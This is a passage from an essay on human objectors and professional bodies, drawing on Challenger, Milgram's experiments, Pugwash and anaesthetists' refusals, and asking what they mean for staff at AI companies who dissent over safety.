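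Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to launch Challenger, but his superior in Utah signed it instead. A veto only works if nobody else can sign in the objector's place. AI companies seem far from having such a veto. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release without the executives' agreement.

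After McDonald told investigators what had happened, Thiokol moved him to a lesser job. The company put him in charge of redesigning the joint after members of Congress threatened its contracts. Few objectors have such allies, but his case suggests that people with the authority to stop work need protection from outside their organization.

### Dissenting peers and professional bodies

In Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s, a scientist told volunteers to give a man in the next room increasingly strong electric shocks. The shocks were fake and the man was an actor, but 26 of 40 volunteers (65%) went all the way to 450 volts. In another version, each volunteer worked beside two others, who were also actors. One actor refused to continue at 150 volts and the other at 210. Of the 40 volunteers in this version, 4 (10%) went to 450 volts.

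In another of Milgram's experiments, the volunteer did a supporting task while someone else pressed the switch, and 37 of 40 volunteers stayed to the end. Dividing the labour increased compliance, while seeing others refuse greatly reduced it.

A single refusal may not be enough. The psychologist Jerry Burger repeated part of the study in 2009, stopping at 150 volts for ethical reasons. Of the volunteers who first saw one person refuse, 63% were willing to go on, compared with 70% of those who saw nobody refuse. The difference could easily be due to chance. The experiments lasted about an hour and involved strangers who had nothing to lose by walking out. Engineers have years to think and a salary at stake, so the percentages won't apply to them.

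It probably matters for AI companies that Milgram's actors stopped, rather than warning that the shocks might kill the man and then continuing. When Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed at Anthropic, colleagues saw that they could say such things safely, but also that people who say them keep working. Coxon, who resigned, is closer to Milgram's actors, but he was only one person. His example did reach some people outside the company. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites reporting that his resignation was a large part of the motive for a bipartisan safety bill under negotiation in the Senate.

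Professional bodies can give researchers peers who don't share their employer. The best-known example is the Pugwash conferences, which Rotblat helped to found. The first was held in the Canadian village of Pugwash in July 1957, where 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War talked in private, as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments. In 1962 American and Soviet participants proposed sealed automatic instruments that could detect underground nuclear tests with fewer foreign inspectors. Both governments took the idea seriously, but the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground tests, so the instruments weren't needed for it. Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

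Historians still argue about how much Pugwash changed. Soviet scientists could attend only with their government's permission, and many Western participants already advised their own governments, so participants had influence but not much independence. Pugwash was valuable because it let experts check their beliefs about the other side with people from that side, though it did little to stop anyone from designing weapons. Staff at American and Chinese AI companies have few places to do this, and Mikita Balesni's experience won't encourage them to create more. He says OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

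A professional body has more power when its members need its approval to work. In February 2006 two anaesthetists withdrew hours before they were due to take part in an execution in California. The state postponed it and has not executed anyone since, although court rulings and later governors also contributed. In 2010 the American Board of Anesthesiology announced that members who took part in lethal injections could lose their certification. Several states used less qualified people instead, as the replaceability claim predicts. AI researchers need no certificate, so a government would have to require a licence to train the largest models before a professional body could have the same power over these researchers.
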